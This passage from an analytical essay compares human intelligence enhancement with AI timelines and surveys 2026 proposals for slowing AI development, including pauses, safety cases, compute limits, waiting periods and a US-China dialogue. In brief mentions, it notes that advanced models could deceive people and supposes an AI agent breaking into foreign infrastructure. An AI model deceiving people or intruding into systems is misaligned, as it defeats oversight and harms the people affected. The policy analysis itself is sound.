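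Bostrom's later paper on timing (2026) weakens this conclusion, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an AGI to experiment on. If he is right, control research also depends heavily on trial and error, and extreme intelligence gives it less of a special advantage. The human-pace argument also relies on governments. More intelligent negotiators would still have to wait for elections and ratification votes, so *b* may be close to 1 for the institutions that premise 3 depends on.

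### Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification

In a 2025 essay, Benson-Tilsen grants that many enhanced people would work on building dangerous AI, but still expects amplification to lower the overall risk. The essay gives only the case in favour and leaves the case against to later parts.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is the reversal test, from Bostrom's work on human enhancement. If humanity would not be safer with less intelligent people, then raising intelligence would probably help, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the best one. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't really a proof.

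Someone worried about AI could reasonably answer yes to the question, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to build AI and might never manage it. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects cognitive enhancement to be harmful, according to *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's strategy chapter. He also points out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. Another problem is that the test compares levels of intelligence. A civilisation that had always been more intelligent might be safer than ours, but the practical question is what would happen if people became more intelligent in the middle of a race to build AI.

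Benson-Tilsen next argues that abundance would weaken the motive to build AGI. People mostly justify building it by the benefits it would bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap energy and better entertainment. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these things, fewer people would want to gamble on AGI, and those who did would find it harder to defend. A richer society could also afford to monitor AI research more closely. Benson-Tilsen also speculates that some gifted children are drawn to AI because they have too few peers to do science with, and would be less drawn to it if there were many more children like them.

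But abundance also pays for chips and researchers. Yudkowsky has argued that economic growth increases the risk from AI, and his support for amplification is one of Benson-Tilsen's stated reasons for favouring it. The reading group's notes contain the opposite view of growth, so the question is unsettled. A bigger problem is that abundance doesn't remove every motive for building AI. A government that fears a rival will get there first would keep pursuing AI even if its citizens had good housing and long lives.

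His third argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People who just want to build a powerful AI can also learn from each failure and try again, because a system that doesn't work doesn't kill anyone. People who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to rely on theory. Extra brainpower should therefore help them more.

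The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have the opposite worry. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* reports their argument that enhancement would speed up science and so make it easier for malicious people to create new weapons of mass destruction. As a rough illustration, suppose that designing such a weapon takes an IQ of at least 145, which about one person in 740 has. If the average rises by 5 points and the spread stays the same, about one person in 260 has it. The number of possible attackers nearly triples, and so does the number of people who could work on defences, but the defenders would have to stop every attack. The balance may be better for AI safety, because one good method could protect everyone if every developer used it.

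Benson-Tilsen also thinks smarter leaders of AI research would be more likely to stop, because hardly any of them want to die and a sufficiently intelligent person would see the danger as vividly as some people saw exponential growth in the first weeks of a pandemic. If many people who were obviously more able than today's researchers said that nobody should build AGI, the researchers would also find it harder to carry on.

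Recent history is a reason to doubt that seeing the danger of AI would lead people to slow its development. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and their companies went on building more capable systems. Someone who sees the danger clearly may still continue if they expect a rival to build AGI anyway.

Benson-Tilsen's general reply to such objections is that if society turns extra intelligence into extra danger, something must be badly wrong with society, and fixing it will also take a lot of brainpower. This is reasonable in the long run, but it helps only if the people who would fix society grow up before someone builds the AI.

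### Joining brains to computers

Merging people with computers might seem to avoid the choice between slow humans and fast machines. Altman and Kurzweil both expect such a merger. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superhuman minds built on the plan of the human brain would avoid the alignment problem if they arrived before AGI. It counts people with brain implants or enlarged brains, and software copies of human brains, among these minds.

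How fast a merged mind could think depends on how much of the work the brain still does. If the brain does a tenth of the work at its usual speed, the whole system can be at most ten times as fast as the person was before, however good the computer is. A rival whose brain does only a hundredth of the work could be up to a hundred times as fast. Without competition, a merged mind could keep a fairly human pace, but competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to the computer, until the merged mind was almost entirely an AI.

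In a discussion of *SRG 4*, one commenter suggested that teams of people and increasingly capable AI could become superintelligent and keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first commenter agreed but thought people would still supply initiative and creativity. That may be true for a while, but it wouldn't guarantee control once people can't check the AI's work.

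Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that merging with machines would let people keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that screens already deliver information to the brain very efficiently. A much better interface would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing skills and beliefs, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores these. Even if someone solved that problem, a person who could run ten computers by thought would be competing with an AI that could run a million of them ten thousand times faster.

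Bostrom similarly argued that sending data into the brain faster would hardly help unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster, and that replacing nearly all of the brain would amount to building an AI and putting it inside a skull.

Software copies of brains, known as whole brain emulations, would move at a machine's pace from the start. They might keep human values, but their owners could copy them and run them on faster chips, so they wouldn't have the long cycle time of premise 1. Someone might then build a different kind of AI. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's analysis of this "second transition". Humanity would have to survive both transitions, but the second might be less explosive than a direct jump to AI, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous, and the people or emulations in charge would be closer in ability to the new AI.

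The same reasoning applies if enhanced humans come before AI. Suppose that going straight to AI has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that the transition to enhanced humans has a 3% chance. For the longer route to be safer, the enhanced would have to reduce the risk of the later AI transition to below about 17.5%, since

$$(1 - 0.03) \times (1 - 0.175) \approx 0.80.$$

That is a modest improvement, so the longer route looks good if enhanced humans handle AI even slightly better than we do. It looks much worse if the transition to enhanced humans itself carries more than a 3% risk.

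Research on the brain could also bring AI sooner. Bostrom feared that work on emulation would first produce AI that copied some of the brain's methods without copying a whole human mind. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same concern about interfaces, because even a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers new ideas.

### When the first cohort would grow up

A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would be born in 2028 and turn 25 in 2053. In 2014 Bostrom allowed five to ten years for collecting the genetic data, ten for enough parents to start using the technique, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up. Because this would take 35 to 45 years in total, he thought genetic enhancement was unlikely to have much effect on society before the middle of the century. He also thought attitudes could change quickly once parents saw that it worked. The share of Americans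 who said they would use IVF to treat infertility rose from 18% in the early years of IVF research to 53% shortly after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

Forecasts for AI vary by decades, partly because they are about different things. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and have superintelligence about a year later. The group has since revised its dates more than once. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. This extrapolates from a horizon that METR can no longer measure reliably, and a system that could do a year-long programming task half the time would not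 necessarily be superintelligent.

In July 2026, the combined prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker standard requires a single system that does well in a text-based Turing test, in standard exams and at an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to pass a longer and tougher Turing test, answer expert-level questions, write good code and direct a robot to assemble a model car. A system could meet either standard without being able to take over all human research.

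In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AGI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

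| Forecast | What would arrive | Date | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | About early 2028 | Newborn at most |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Under 1 |
| Metaculus | General AI | October 2032 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 22 |

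In the *AI 2027* scenario and on both Metaculus dates, AI arrives decades before the first cohort of enhanced children could contribute. Lowering the age at which they can contribute wouldn't change the order, since even twelve-year-olds would be too late if general AI arrived before 2040.

The experts' forecast is the only one in the table that gives the cohort a good chance. If AGI arrives in 2050 and superintelligence takes at least another three years, the children will turn 25 just in time. The forecast's condition also matters. Treated as the views of a single forecaster, the medians give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 40% chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance of no AGI this century, so there is about a 60% chance that the children reach 22 before AGI exists. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating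 progress. Adjusting the dates earlier to allow for this makes the cohort less likely to be in time.

The children would have to be capable enough to make a difference, as well as arrive in time. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the score in the earlier example adds about 5 IQ points, so most of the 2027 cohort would be well within the normal range. Repeated selection in the laboratory could produce far more able people, but it doesn't yet work in humans. If it became possible in 2037 and took five years, the children would be born in 2043 and turn 25 in 2068, 18 years after the experts' median date for AGI.

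*Biological superintelligence* expresses the hope that AI more capable than GPT-4 but short of AGI could accelerate the biological research. This could shorten the wait before 2037, and perhaps the five years in the laboratory, but the children would still have to grow up. A commenter on the paper thought genetic engineering could probably raise intelligence, but would take too long to help before AGI if it was done on embryos. The commenter thought altering adults would be quicker, but harder and less effective.

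### Augmentation with and without a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to augment itself, but they don't think augmented people could ever compete with a superintelligence, or keep pace with AI if its development is unrestrained. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare trying to keep pace to racing a cyborg horse against the Ford Model T, introduced in 1908. A cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as the fastest racing car, they say, but nobody would have built one before or around the same time as the first racing cars, even if they had started work two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

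The comparison between cars and cyborg horses is about which technology becomes possible first. A car designer can choose any engine and wheels that work, and replace them in the next model, while the builder of a cyborg horse has to make every part work with a living animal. Enhancing a brain is similarly constrained, while an AI developer can discard a whole design and start again. The analogy illustrates this difference but can't show how large it is for minds. It also leaves out the possibility that people could deliberately delay AI to give human enhancement time to catch up.

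Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI research. They describe human augmentation as no substitute for a halt, but think that smarter people might find a way out of the danger during one. Augmentation would then not have to outpace AI research, because the augmented people would only need to solve the problem before anyone starts building AI again.

The cohort dates give a rough idea of how long the halt would have to last. If general AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, as Metaculus predicts, people would have to hold it back for 21 years for the 2027 cohort to turn 25, and for 31 years to give that cohort a decade of research. Waiting for the far more able cohort from repeated selection would make it 46 years. If general AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, the experts' date, the 31 years would fall to 13 and the 46 years to 28.

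A halt of that length would have to survive many changes of government. Benson-Tilsen agrees that Yudkowsky's plan depends on delaying AGI first, but he calls such a delay unstable and doubts that social disapproval alone could stop AGI for a century. If the halt broke down early, the world might get the worst combination, with AI arriving before the enhanced adults and with decades of better chips to run it.

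Some writers think the danger is too unlikely to justify the halt. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. His conclusion depends on the danger being very improbable. The developers in Bostrom's timing models accept quite large risks, and still sometimes do best by waiting.

But Bostrom doesn't recommend waiting for a new generation of enhanced humans either. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his 2026 paper as finding that the best delays are usually months or single-digit years. Even if a nine-year pause began when the first cohort was born, they would still be children when it ended. The finding depends on counting deaths during the wait, which Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably consider less important than the risk to everyone.

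How much a halt would achieve also depends on the method of enhancement. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection might have significant effects within fifty years, but probably not drastic ones. Their forecast covered embryo selection alone, not repeated selection in the laboratory. If parents had only embryo selection, a halt until 2053 would give a first cohort of somewhat more able people time to grow up and start work on an AI problem that ordinary researchers had already been studying for a quarter of a century.

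## Whether AI development could be held to a human pace

If enhanced humans would be safer than machines because they would be slower, slowing the machines might give the same protection. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a general strategy of this kind, which he called differential technological development. Societies would try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so overall progress need not slow down.

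Halving the speed of AI development (*a*) raises the earlier ratio *b/a* as much as doubling the speed of preparation (*b*). Safety researchers might double *b* with more money and better tools. Governments can't easily hurry elections and ratification votes, so their ratio improves mainly if AI development slows down.

It is hard to delay only the harmful research. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building its successor. Most proposals therefore restrict something easier to identify, such as the start of a large training run or the number of chips a company may use.

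### Company promises and the pauses of 2026

The simplest restriction is a company's own promise. Many AI companies have made if-then commitments, promising to have certain safeguards in place if a system gains a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described these commitments as often vague and thinly justified, but defended them as first versions that companies could improve. Companies can also weaken them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

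Competition is the usual reason for such retreats. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might each prefer that everyone slow down, but would be at a disadvantage if they did so alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

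Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had become convinced that companies must slow the rate at which AI gains new abilities, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
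2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, which can continue without public releases, and outsiders would see less of what was coming.

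Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (reported by ETV Bharat in September). President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the Associated Press reported a broader pause that September. Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

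| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Training in higher-risk practice environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until confident of additional safeguards |
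| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

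Outsiders can hardly check whether a company has paused AI development, because its products don't reveal which systems it is training. Amodei's evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He concedes that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

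In a separate investigation, METR used such access to study Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. It concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but feared that the details would show other companies how to go faster. The public may therefore have to trust the evaluators as well as the company.

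Evaluators would also have to notice a breach quickly. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Australian government took 83 days to learn of the Medicare intrusion, and a secret training run that went unnoticed for that long could erase most of such a lead.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help outsiders detect a broken promise, but they don't set a pace for AI development, and the accord is voluntary. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that only a law could make every company comply.

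### Evidence of safety before training

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators could require one before a company trains a powerful model, which would let them intervene earlier than they do now. The US government delayed some releases in 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

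Amodei's outline for a federal law would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. It would also let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safeguards were adequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar series of thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

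Any threshold needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can often predict a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so a regulator could ask for the prediction before the large run begins.

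However, two companies' perplexity figures are comparable only if both use the same text and split it into words or word fragments in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without lowering its perplexity, so a company could comply with the threshold while building a system with the abilities the threshold was meant to limit. Evaluators could catch some of this by testing models on secret texts and practical tasks, but only if the company showed them every model.

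How much a safety case would slow AI depends on the standard of proof. Karnofsky thought that a mature understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades. If regulators demanded that much understanding before the next large training run, the delay might last about as long as a generation of enhanced children takes to grow up. He recommended that companies try imperfect safety practices and revise them often, which would delay AI far less.

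### Limits on computing power

AI hardware is easier to monitor than research ideas. Training a leading AI system takes a huge number of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and run in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. If governments limited the size of training runs, they could look for violations by tracking chip sales and power use and by inspecting data centres. Small or scattered sites would be harder to find.

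Current American proposals have a narrower purpose. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export restrictions, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The bills could slow AI development in China but would not limit training in the United States. Congress was still negotiating them at the end of November.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as software improved. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer can train an equally capable system with a third of the computing power after one year and 1/243 of it after five. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites. This problem would be worst for a halt lasting decades, such as one long enough for enhanced children to grow up. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a strict limit should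 also slow software improvements.

If companies kept accumulating chips during a pause, the progress it delayed might also arrive all at once when it ended. The computing power used in training runs has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. If governments froze the size of training runs for two years while companies kept expanding their supply of chips at that rate, a company could then train a system with 16 to 25 times as much computing power. By the rough conversion used earlier, that increase corresponds to 18 to 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

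Governments could prevent such a jump by raising the limit gradually or by also restricting chip production. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, though they would still want some to serve customers. The problem is much smaller for short delays, because training power grows by only about a fifth in six weeks.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

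Another option is to slow recursive self-improvement directly. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities, though the model may do safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

The waiting period is more like the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's pile manageable than the control rod he compares it to, because it adds time between rounds of development without reducing how much each round improves the next. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 90-day wait makes each round 50% longer. If automation cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes each round four times as long. The rule would therefore have the most effect when the danger of a runaway is greatest.

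Longer rounds give institutions more time to act on a warning. In the earlier example with one-month rounds, a problem had to appear about 30 rounds before it became irreversible. Adding the 90-day wait to each round would reduce that to eight rounds, while adding Anthropic's 14 days would reduce it only to about 20.

These figures overstate the benefit, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait. A company could also label capability research as safety research, or claim that a new model did not advance the frontier. Evaluators could look for evasion in the records of which model did which work, but they would need enough expertise to recognise a disguised project. Checking a secret laboratory in another country would be much harder.

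### An agreement with China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down, a delay of a year or two could erase its lead. He wants to reduce this problem by restricting China's access to chips, but a country losing access to chips has little reason to trust a proposal for joint restraint. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

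Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither statement mentions a limit on AI development.

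The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the important questions are what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

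A treaty to slow AI would need more intrusive checks than any of the other measures. Inspectors would have to count chips, find undeclared data centres, and tell whether a declared one was training a new model or only running an old one. Governments would also want to protect military and commercial secrets. The history of the nuclear treaty suggests that the negotiations alone could take longer than the slowdown Amodei wants.

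### Objections to slowing at all

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November. These motives are good reason to demand proof that a company has slowed down, but they don't show that slowing would be harmful. A company that profits from a slower race also has less reason to cheat.

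A more serious worry is that the rules would give too much power to officials or the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules and keep out competitors. Courts could review the officials' decisions, and lawmakers could exempt companies too small to train frontier models, but neither safeguard would stop the largest companies from influencing the rules.

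Slowing AI could also delay medical treatments. Amodei takes this seriously because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His proposals would let doctors and scientists keep using existing models, which limits the harm but doesn't remove it, since the next model might find a cure that existing ones can't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI is an ordinary technology, and they prefer making society more resilient.

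Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A ban would need the same international checks as a slowdown, and every country would have to accept it indefinitely.

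### A year or two

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently enough to be worth studying for these dangers. Researchers can learn far more from present models. Bostrom wants to pause late for a similar reason, since an advanced system would then be available to study. If they are right, one year near the dangerous stage could be worth several earlier ones for safety research.

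Two years is a short time for institutions, though. One round of embryo enhancement takes 26 years, and even China's response to embryo editing took 27 months. These two years would come on top of whatever time remained anyway, so they could be enough if governments had already begun to act.

Delaying the critical level by even two years would require a much larger slowdown than any company has tried. If AI were one year from that level at the present pace, it would have to progress at a third of that pace to take three years instead. If every company repeated Anthropic's six-week delay once a year, progress would slow by only about a tenth.

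OpenAI's proposal would only partly tie AI to the pace of human improvement. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would raise the limits as human capabilities grow or as confidence in safety techniques increases. Embryo selection might improve people by only about 5 IQ points per generation, but confidence in safety techniques could increase within months.
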